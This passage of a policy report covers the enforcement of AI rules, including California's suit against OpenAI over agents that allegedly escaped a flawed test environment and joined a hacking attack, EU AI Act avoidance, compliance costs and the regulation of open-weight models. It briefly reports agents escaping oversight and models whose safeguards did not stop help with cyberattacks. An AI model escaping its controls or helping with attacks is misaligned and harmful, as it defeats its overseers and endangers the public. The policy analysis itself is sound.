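The Hugging Face attack drew a much stronger response. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 15 November (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Four months from attack to lawsuit is fast for a government. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations during that time (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

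California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

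The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53, so the case is weak evidence about how well the new law works. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they deal with misleading and endangering the public, whereas SB 53 mainly penalises a developer for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework. The suit still gives frontier developers reason to expect legal trouble in California when their models cause harm, whatever happens under SB 53.

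New York and Illinois have no record yet, because their laws are not in force.

### Staff per company

An enforcer that oversees ten companies can learn a lot about each, but one that oversees thousands must mostly wait for complaints. The figures below compare the AI Office with American wage inspectors, using the earlier estimates of the number of frontier developers and deployers.

| Enforcer and rule | Staff | Organisations | Staff per organisation |
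|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models | 36 | About 10 | 3.6 |
| Two AI Office enforcement units, general-purpose models | 71 | More than 30 | About 2 |
| US Wage and Hour Division, federal wage law | 611 | 12 million | 1 for every 20,000 |
| National authorities, AI Act rules for deployers | Not known | About 3 million | Not known |

The second row overstates staffing, because some of the 71 people also supervise chatbots and other systems. The first row may overstate it too. The Commission asks the makers of the most capable models to deal with four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. If the 36 staff divided their time evenly, each company would get less than one person per risk. Legal cases also take people away from evaluation. The complaint against OpenAI alone names eight state lawyers besides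 Bonta.

The AI Office has tens of thousands of times as many staff per frontier developer as the US has wage inspectors per workplace. It knows who the companies are and can write to all of them in one week. Its difficulties so far have been with access to models, the exemption for testing, and incidents that the companies themselves missed. Doubling its staff would help it evaluate models faster but wouldn't change the exemption.

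The shortage of staff matters much more for deployers. If EU countries together employed one inspector for every 20,000 deployers, the American ratio for wage enforcement, they would have 150 inspectors for three million organisations. At 50 checks each, the inspectors would reach 7,500 organisations a year, or one in 400.

Most deployers have few duties under the AI Act, so inspectors could concentrate on those that use high-risk systems. If there were 300,000 such deployers, the same inspectors would reach 2.5% of them a year. A small company with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000, so its expected fine would be €1,500 a year, even if inspectors always recognised a breach and always imposed the maximum. Inspectors would do better if they chose suspicious companies, as American wage inspectors do in fast food. But if they missed breaches as often as New York City's reviewers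 did, the expected fine would fall from €1,500 to less than €100.

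## How do companies end up outside an AI rule?

Many firms that an inspector would miss did not set out to break the law. Some have arranged their business so that the rule does not apply to them. Others are too small to afford compliance or have never heard of the rule. Still others sell to European or American users from another country without registering.

### Avoidance within the law

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, searched the EU's AI Act for weak points, as a security team does with its own software. They included only conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. They sorted this conduct into three tiers: staying out of the Act's scope, using an exemption, and moving into a category with lighter duties.

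A firm could try to escape the Act through its definition of an AI system, which requires some autonomy. If its software ranks job applicants, for example, the firm could have a recruiter approve each ranking, then argue that the software only gives advice. Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too much on such advice, so applicants might be no safer. The firm's argument may well fail in court, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and so can hardly exclude every system that a human oversees.

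The Act also waives some documentation duties for general-purpose models released under a free and open licence. A company could publish a model's weights, restrict how people may use them and still claim the waiver. The company would gain little, because developers of the most capable models don't qualify and other developers must still have a copyright policy.

A company could move a product into a less regulated category by marketing it differently. Software that assesses students is classed as high-risk, while a general-purpose model carries fewer duties, so the company could sell the same product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

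| Tier | Precedent in another field | Evidence under AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seed producers altered crops with radiation, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover | Predicted for the EU; employers in New York City use a similar argument |
| Exemptions | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research | "Open" models with restrictive licences exist, but not provably to escape the Act |
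| Categories | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which had looser environmental rules | Schools already use general models, but the sellers' motives are unknown |

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act, but most of the Act was not yet in force when they wrote. The best evidence comes from New York City's hiring law. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that several employers had dropped their audits when the city narrowed a definition. The employers said their recruiters had enough say in hiring decisions to put them outside the law. One lawyer doubted that this argument holds if software discards hundreds of applications and leaves a recruiter with 30.

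Other employers discussed not using the software on candidates in New York City, but it is unclear whether any did so. Some may have decided that "publishing" an audit meant showing it only to candidates. If that reading is wrong, those employers were breaking the law rather than avoiding it. Fleischer-Black's sources were lawyers and auditors who advise employers, so they could describe the arguments but not how many employers relied on them.

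### Thresholds and self-classification

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to need extra duties. California's threshold is ten times higher. Training at California's threshold cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, so only well-funded companies could reach it. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will gradually reach it too.

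Developers might also deliberately stay below a threshold. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation, and get nearly the same performance on some tests with much less computing. They can also spread training over many devices, which makes the total computing hard to measure. Yew and colleagues cite no developer that did either to escape the Act, though outsiders would struggle to notice one that had.

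The savings from avoiding compliance look too small to tempt a frontier developer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and its estimate was based on a draft of the Act. But even if the true cost were several times higher, avoiding it would be a poor reason to build a weaker model.

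Thresholds based on a firm's size can discourage growth. The EU's relief for small and medium-sized firms used to end as soon as a company outgrew the official definition, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The 2026 amendment extended it to firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue, as The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* reported. Firms now lose the relief at a larger size, when they can better afford the added cost.

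Under many rules, firms also classify themselves. In the EU, the provider of a system in a listed high-risk area, such as hiring, may conclude that its system is not high-risk. It must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities may ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register but reduced the information required, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

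This gives European inspectors a list of companies that say the main rules don't apply to them, which New York City lacks. Inspectors could ask for the assessments that look least convincing, though shorter entries will make those harder to pick out. The list will also omit providers who believe their software isn't AI. The main high-risk duties start in December 2027, so it is too early to know how many providers will exempt themselves.

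Companies can also dispute which role they play. Providers have more duties than deployers, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. To avoid this, a deployer might change the written instructions it gives a model instead of retraining it, even if the effect is the same. Yew and colleagues cite a similar dispute under EU data protection law, in which Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, had to tell students how their data was used.

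### What compliance costs a small firm

Yew and colleagues attribute the temptation to avoid the Act to the cost of compliance, which could reach €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures come from work based on the same late-2020 study for the European Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*), which the think tank CEPS led with two consultancies taking part.

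The €400,000 figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act. It said in 2021 that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay that much for one high-risk product. It also put the total cost to European businesses at €31 billion over five years.

CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the study had estimated the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control its own work. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. The Center had probably added the yearly maintenance cost to the highest setup estimate to get €401,400.

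CEPS also objected to how the Center had used the 17%. That percentage applies only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be about 10% of all AI systems, and only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. The €31 billion total seems to assume that the 17% applies to all AI investment.

Whether to count the cost of the quality management system depends on the firm. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, defended including it because the system costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That is plausible for an industrial machinery manufacturer, but a five-person start-up probably doesn't have one, so the higher figure is closer to what it would pay.

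Axel Voss (2022) calculated that this cost would cut profits by 40% at a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. He called this an average small or medium-sized firm, but €10 million is the EU's upper limit for a "small" business, and most firms are far below it. The table applies his method to firms of other sizes, using CEPS's higher estimate.

| Yearly turnover | Profit at a 10% margin | First-year cost as a share of profit | Cost in later years as a share of profit |
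|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €200,000 | 201% | 36% |
| €10 million | €1 million | 40% | 7% |
| €100 million | €10 million | 4% | 0.7% |

Small firms also have little financial reason to pay these costs. For a firm with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum fine is €60,000, which is less than the annual cost of maintaining a quality management system. Even if detection were certain, complying would cost the firm more than the fine, unless it also stood to lose its product or its customers. For the firm with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is €300,000, so compliance after the first year costs less than the expected fine if the chance of detection exceeds 24%.

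The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put operating costs at €300,000 a year, about four times CEPS's figure for maintenance. The association's members would pay these costs, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The 2026 amendment has since cut some of the paperwork for smaller firms.

Some small firms will leave the market instead of paying to comply or breaking the law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave.

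### Ignorance and new names

Ignorance of the law is probably more common with AI rules than with the minimum wage. Employers know that there is a minimum wage, but a recruiter who buys CV-scoring software may not even think of it as AI. The dates also change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the main high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, have been delayed by 16 months, so anyone relying on what they learned in 2025 has the wrong date.

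A letter from the regulator will bring a company that didn't know about the rule into compliance only if complying is cheap. A start-up that learns compliance will cost €71,400 a year may decide to go on as before, and it is then evading the rule knowingly. In the Brazilian studies of informal firms, explaining how to register usually had little effect.

Small sellers can also avoid the higher fines for repeat offenders, which work only if the enforcer recognises the offender. The owner of an obscure app can reopen it under another name, whereas a company with millions of users would lose most of them by doing this. To recognise small sellers who offend again, regulators would have to record who is behind each service as well as its name.

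### Serving users from abroad

The AI Act applies to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, and it requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative there. A foreign seller who knows this and doesn't register is evading the law.

Companies might also find arguably lawful ways to serve Europeans from abroad. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could run its model outside the EU and have a person there make the final decision. For example, an overseas agency could use AI to rank candidates for a European employer, then send back only the names its staff had chosen. The agency would argue that a human decision, not an AI output, had reached Europe. The Act's drafters partly foresaw this and wrote that it should cover output "intended to be used" in the EU, to prevent circumvention.

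These are predictions, but Google has tried a related argument in the United States. When people sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data, Google said the law did not apply because the processing happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Other courts may reason differently, but the ruling suggests that moving servers is not enough to avoid a law when the people affected stay where they are.

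A small foreign seller doesn't need such arguments. It can put an app online and never register. The law still applies, but the seller has no office for the regulator to inspect and no assets for it to seize. Large foreign developers are easier to reach because they have customers and staff in Europe, and the AI Office could send its first requests for information to companies on three continents. No one appears to have counted the AI services that reach Europeans from abroad without a required filing.

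### The case for exempting small firms

Compliance is a heavy burden for small firms, and few of them would be caught breaking a rule, so legislators might exempt them and regulate only large developers, as the American frontier laws mostly do. Legislators might instead put a light duty on the firms that build products, since those firms know best how people will use them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that such a light duty can be worse than no rule (*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026).

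In this model, a general developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. First the regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The general developer then decides how much to invest. The specialist either builds on that investment and shares the revenue with the developer, or withdraws, in which case neither earns anything.

The simplest version considers only safety. Suppose each unit of safety adds one unit of revenue, the two firms split the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is therefore 0.5, and each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

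Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, just below the 0.5 the firms would have reached without the rule. The general developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.240 and receives 0.245, barely enough to stay in business, while the general developer receives 0.245 and spends nothing. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

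| Minimum safety required | Added by general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the general developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 from the general developer, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

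In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. Above 0.5, the rule improves safety, but the specialist pays for nearly all of it.

When the rule binds both firms, each can invest knowing that the other must too, and both earn more than they would without a rule. A promise alone could not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by investing less once the general developer had committed.

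Laufer and colleagues extend the model to firms that invest in both safety and performance. They prove that if each firm would invest in both without a rule, some weak requirement on the specialist alone reduces safety. Letting the firms negotiate how to share the revenue did not prevent this in their simulations.

The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment and that there is one specialist, who can add to the AI model's safety but not reduce it. Laufer and colleagues leave open what happens when several firms compete, which could matter a great deal because a general developer that stopped investing in safety might lose its specialists to a rival. Laufer adds in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the mathematical model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

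The model also assumes penalties strict enough that nobody ignores the rule, which is unrealistic for small specialists. In the example with a requirement of 0.49, a specialist who ignored the rule would add 0.25 of safety and earn 0.063 instead of 0.005, so the weak rule gives it a strong reason to evade. If the general developer had counted on compliance and added nothing, the product's safety would be 0.25, half its level without a rule.

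This supports exempting small specialists only if the general developer has duties of its own. In the example, a requirement of 0.5 on the general developer alone raises safety to 0.75 without any inspection of specialists. Exempting the specialist still sacrifices some safety, because safety reaches 1.0 when the rule binds both and both comply. The AI Act regulates both groups, so it is not the kind of law that fares worst in the model.

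New York City's hiring law puts the duty to comply on employers, not on the companies that sell them software. According to Fleischer-Black, several of those companies still published audits of their own products, partly to attract customers. An audit doesn't set a minimum level of safety, but this shows that a rule on buyers can also lead sellers to do more.

### Could AI make compliance cheap enough?

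If compliance became cheap, governments would have less reason to exempt anyone. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI itself will make it cheap. AI agents could test a company's system, search it for weaknesses, draft the required reports, watch for incidents and write to the regulator. Some burdens would remain, such as guarding a data centre, running tests that need human participants, and waiting out any period the law imposes before a release.

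The paper proposes that legislators write an "automatability trigger" into the law, so that a rule takes effect only once officials have found a tool that performs the required check accurately and cheaply. In the paper's example, the tool must misclassify no more than 1% of models either way and cost at most $10,000 per model. The trigger would limit the cost for every firm, whereas a computing threshold only spares firms that can't afford it.

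The paper acknowledges the obvious risk that dangerous capabilities might arrive before the tools do, so that the rule comes too late. Officials would also have to predict what a tool would save real companies, which the paper expects to be difficult.

Cheaper compliance would bring in firms that want to obey the law but can't afford to. It would do less about firms that have other reasons for not complying. An employer in New York City that hides a poor audit result is worried about lawsuits rather than the auditor's fee, and no reduction in cost would let a seller of banned software comply.

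At the odds of detection calculated earlier for inspectors at American staffing levels, a provider with a turnover of €2 million has an expected fine of at most €1,500 a year. If it complies only when that is cheaper than risking a fine, it would not do so until its yearly compliance cost of €71,400 fell by 98%. If automation cut the cost to €10,000, the chance of detection would still have to reach 17% for compliance to be the cheaper choice.

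## What can still be enforced once a model's weights are public?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can see how people use it, block abusive accounts, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends this control, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer cannot recall copies and has no record of how people use them on their own machines. Anyone with the weights can also modify the model, sometimes in ways that weaken its safeguards.

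### How close open models are to the best closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open model on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

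Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured an average gap of four months between open and closed models from January to May 2026. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. However, some private testers run open models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a degraded version would make the model look worse than it is.

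For safety rules, the gap between open-weight and closed models matters most in hacking skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October.

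Some American politicians think open models have already come too close to closed ones. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China wrote in a joint report that nobody can still assume Chinese open models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is only a month or two shorter than Epoch AI's estimate. By either figure, a legally required safeguard on closed models protects the public for about half a year before a similar capability becomes available without it.

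### Who publishes them and who uses them

Most of the strongest open models come from the Chinese companies Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also publish some weights but keep their best models closed. Alibaba also keeps some versions of Qwen closed.

After a seven-month investigation into how American companies use Chinese models, the two House committees concluded that use is already wide but that much of it is hard to track. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). These help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and neither company has paid any Chinese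 developer.

Spending records therefore miss much of this use. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* counts businesses that pay for platforms offering many models, including open ones, and calls this an imperfect proxy. These businesses made up 4.5% of all businesses that spend money on AI in January 2026 and 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

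Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, are far higher. *U.S. tech companies turn to Chinese AI models as domestic costs skyrocket* reports that Chinese models have made up more than 30% of American companies' use there every week since February 2026, up from an average of 11% over the previous year. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* puts the share at 60%. But companies that go to OpenRouter are already shopping around, and a few heavy users can dominate a measure based on volume, so the 60% and the earlier 6% could both be right.

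European evidence is thinner. German companies hardly use Chinese AI applications, according to *KI aus China?* (2026), a press release from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. But a company that runs Qwen inside its own software might not think of it as a Chinese application. *Firmy přecházejí na levnější čínskou AI*, a July news report from the Czech outlet Novinky, names Siemens among the large firms that have deployed Chinese models.

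### Duty by duty

| Duty | What an enforcer can still do after release | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Fine a developer that skipped the tests; run them itself | Developers with staff or assets in its territory |
| Documentation | Demand missing documents | The same developers; deployers, about which models they run |
| Incident reporting | Demand reports from whoever saw the incident | Deployers and companies that run the model for others |
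| Limits on use | Act against services and organisations that break them | Deployers and app sellers, seldom private users |

A fine for skipping required tests comes too late to keep the model off people's computers, but it may deter the developer from skipping them for its next model. Google or Amazon would have to pay such a fine in Europe, but a Chinese developer with no European office could ignore it.

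Open weights make it easier to check whether a developer reported its test results honestly. The AI Office had trouble getting access to Anthropic's closed Mythos model, but anyone with enough computing power can test an open one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found that it was better at hacking than any earlier open model and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. AISI, the British institute, had planned to start testing once the weights were out. Developers could instead give testers the model a few weeks before publishing it, but regulators can enforce that delay only on developers within their legal reach.

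Documentation requirements remain the most enforceable after release, because a developer can still write a missing document. Outsiders can check the documented size and structure of a model against its weights, but not the training data or the amount of computing used. The House committees also point out that someone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees' recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Large companies could produce one. DoorDash, for example, evidently knows which models it runs, since it could count them for the committees.

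Publishing a model's weights weakens incident reporting rules the most. The deadlines in California and New York start when the developer discovers an incident, and the publisher of an open model may never hear of one. Those who notice are the victims and whoever was running the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker's hacking tool ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek would have had no logs to search if the attacker ran a private copy. A duty to report therefore has to fall on deployers, and on cloud companies that run open models for customers. The AI Act will put such a duty on deployers of high-risk systems, but criminals won't report their own attacks.

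Limits on use are enforceable against anyone who offers a service to the public. New York City's hiring law applies whether an employer's scoring software runs on an open or closed model. The developer can also write limits into its licence, but then it has to discover the breach and sue. Licences seem to work better for charging large companies. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A licence is unlikely to deter someone who makes illegal images at home. Sites that host models can remove versions built for such purposes, but not the copies people already have.

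An order to withdraw a dangerous model runs into the same difficulty. Companies that depend on the model would also need time to comply. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

### The EU's partial exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's structure and use. These developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there, which can leave an enforcer with no local contact.

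The exemption does not cover models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", and developers of other open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open systems, as distinct from models, lose their exemption if they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules.

Many leading open models may fall below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about half the threshold. K2.5 and V3.2 were among the best open models when they came out. Kimi K3, which The Next Web says Moonshot billed as the world's largest open-weight model, may well exceed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but would have to examine it first.

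Developers initially decide for themselves whether the Act's open-source waiver applies. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that regulators cannot verify such claims. He reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences, 12% disclose basic information about their training data, and 88% are accessible in the EU. He treats the missing data as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source. But the waiver doesn't require developers to publish their data, so they are more likely breaching the separate duty to summarise it. That breach is easy to see because the summary must be public.

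Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one under the Act. Commission guidelines published in July 2025 suggest testing whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few modifications come close to that threshold. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research in which further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They also report that the AI Office expects very few modifiers to be covered.

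Someone who modifies an open model may still have legal duties because of what they build with it, as when a start-up turns the model into software for ranking job applicants. But someone who weakens a model's safeguards and uploads the result for anyone to download may have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

### Regulate modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to close this gap. The first is to regulate modifiers directly, which lets the regulator act against the person who made the model more dangerous and tells well-meaning modifiers what to do. The drawback is the number of modifiers. If 200,000 people publish altered models and a regulator can examine 1,000 a year, each faces a 0.5% chance of scrutiny. Williams and colleagues expect some modifiers to ignore the rules if they lack the means to comply or think enforcement is unlikely.

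They therefore suggest a narrow rule. It would apply only if the original model is regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or has other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Those modifiers would have to register, then show that the modified model is safe enough or that they have contained the risk. This might cut the number covered from 200,000 to a few thousand. But people who remove safeguards to misuse a model are the least likely to register. The rule would also miss modified versions of models that are too small to be regulated.

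Another option is to make the original developer reduce the risk from modifications. It can screen customers, monitor how they retrain the model and restrict what they change, and several closed developers already do some of this. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of these measures are impractical for an open model. Before release, though, its developer can still test how dangerous the model might become in other people's hands, leave a margin for error, and withhold the weights if the result is bad. Regulators would have a few dozen organisations to watch instead of hundreds of thousands. But a rule that covers only the original developer has a loophole, because the developer could set up a subsidiary to make modifications that it is not allowed to make itself.

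The third option is to leave modifiers to the courts and to voluntary guidance. Tort law lets people claim damages from someone whose carelessness harmed them. It requires no inspections and applies to risks that legislators did not foresee. But a victim would have to identify the modifier and show that the modification caused the harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from a modified model, partly because this link is hard to prove. Many modifiers are also individuals who could not pay for serious damage.

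Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and binding duties for original developers, with duties for some modifiers later if harm continues. For open models, this approach relies almost entirely on measures taken before release. That is reasonable for a developer in California or Paris, but if the strongest open models keep coming from companies that Western regulators cannot fine, others will have to take on some of the responsibility.

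### Binding users when the developer is abroad

The obvious remaining targets for enforcement are deployers, the organisations that use the models. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, argue that "deployer states", which have many AI users but no leading developers, can still enforce their own rules. Deployers are local, so a state can fine them without another government's help. They are too numerous for a few giants to dominate the market and press for leniency. Those that obey the law have a reason to want it enforced against rivals that don't. And a regulator can more easily hire people who understand how companies use AI than compete with frontier developers for researchers.

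The first part of this argument holds up well. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, gave the House committees documents and briefings about models from developers in China. The committees have proposed, among other measures, banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This ban would be enforced entirely against users, and a contractor that broke it would risk its contracts.

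The claim that a market of many small firms is easier to police is less convincing. Large companies can resist a regulator, but small ones are hard to find, a problem American wage inspectors face. Rivals do not necessarily police each other either. New York City received two complaints about its hiring law in two years, and American shops that refuse to sell illegal e-cigarettes have not managed to drive them off the market. A rival would also have to know which model its competitor uses, which is hard to tell if the competitor has renamed its copy.

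Hacker and colleagues accept that deployer states have much less power over foreign developers. They suggest that these states work together to shape international technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows approved European standards is presumed to comply with the law, which gives foreign sellers a reason to adopt those standards.

Cerqueira Da Costa doubts that such incentives work on the publisher of a free model. The publisher earns nothing from European users, so it loses nothing if the EU shuts it out, and it couldn't keep Europeans from downloading the model anyway. When Meta chose not to release some of its models in the EU, Europeans could still get them elsewhere. Fines may not help either. Five EU regulators imposed about €100 million in fines on Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, and it has refused to pay.

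But some developers release free models for commercial reasons. The House committees describe China's open models as a deliberate strategy to win market share abroad, and say that the developers have begun to charge for them. A developer that wants Siemens as a paying customer could lose the sale if European law forbids Siemens to use an undocumented model. This gives the states where models are used some indirect power over foreign developers, which grows as more of the developers' income comes from large, law-abiding companies.

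Rules on deployers suit harms that come from ordinary use, such as unfair hiring software, but they do nothing about people who want to cause harm. South Korea could have regulated every business and still not have reached whoever attacked its banks. Against deliberate misuse of an open model, a state has to rely on criminal law and better defences. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool without safeguards.

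### The case for open release

Open models also have advantages over closed ones. AISI notes that users can run them privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt them to particular tasks. The developer can't change or discontinue a model that a hospital or ministry already has. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' list prices.

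Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses of open AI that a commercial developer would have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software, but it acknowledges that none of 16 notable open releases came with full details of the training data, which limits how far outsiders can scrutinise them.

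Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies, but an American firm that moves from OpenAI to Alibaba's Qwen may come to rely on Alibaba for the next version. The House committees want the United States to build its own competitive open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

These benefits don't require every model to be open. A duty to test before release, limited to models near the frontier, would not affect the Māori speech model or the cassava app. It would apply to a few dozen developers and hold back weights only when the tests showed a serious danger. The burden would be greatest for companies like Airbnb, which want a powerful model they can run themselves. They might have to wait some months longer for one, or use one from a developer that ignored the rule.

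## How much evasion of AI rules should be expected?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how widely companies and individuals will break AI rules. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, come closest by applying the deterrence condition to India's data protection law. In their example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees, and reputational damage would cost another billion. Complying is cheaper if the company expects at least a 2.9% chance of a penalty. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. Apart from the fine, their inputs are illustrative, and they do not estimate how many companies would comply.

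The estimate below is new, and its percentages look much more precise than they are. It starts with the probability of detection at which firms would do better to comply, and compares this with the probability they likely face. It then assigns each group of firms a rate of non-compliance and weights the groups by how much risk they create. The rates include firms that have never heard of a rule, because hardly any data separate them from deliberate offenders, so the rate of evasion is lower than the rate of non-compliance. The rates exclude firms that have lawfully arranged to fall outside a rule.

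### The odds that would make compliance pay

Dividing the cost of complying by the loss on being caught gives the detection probability above which compliance is cheaper.

| Firm | Saved by not complying | Loss if caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City employer that skips the bias audit for a year | $20,000 | $546,500 | 3.7% |
| Frontier developer that breaks California's law once | $2m | $1m | None is high enough |
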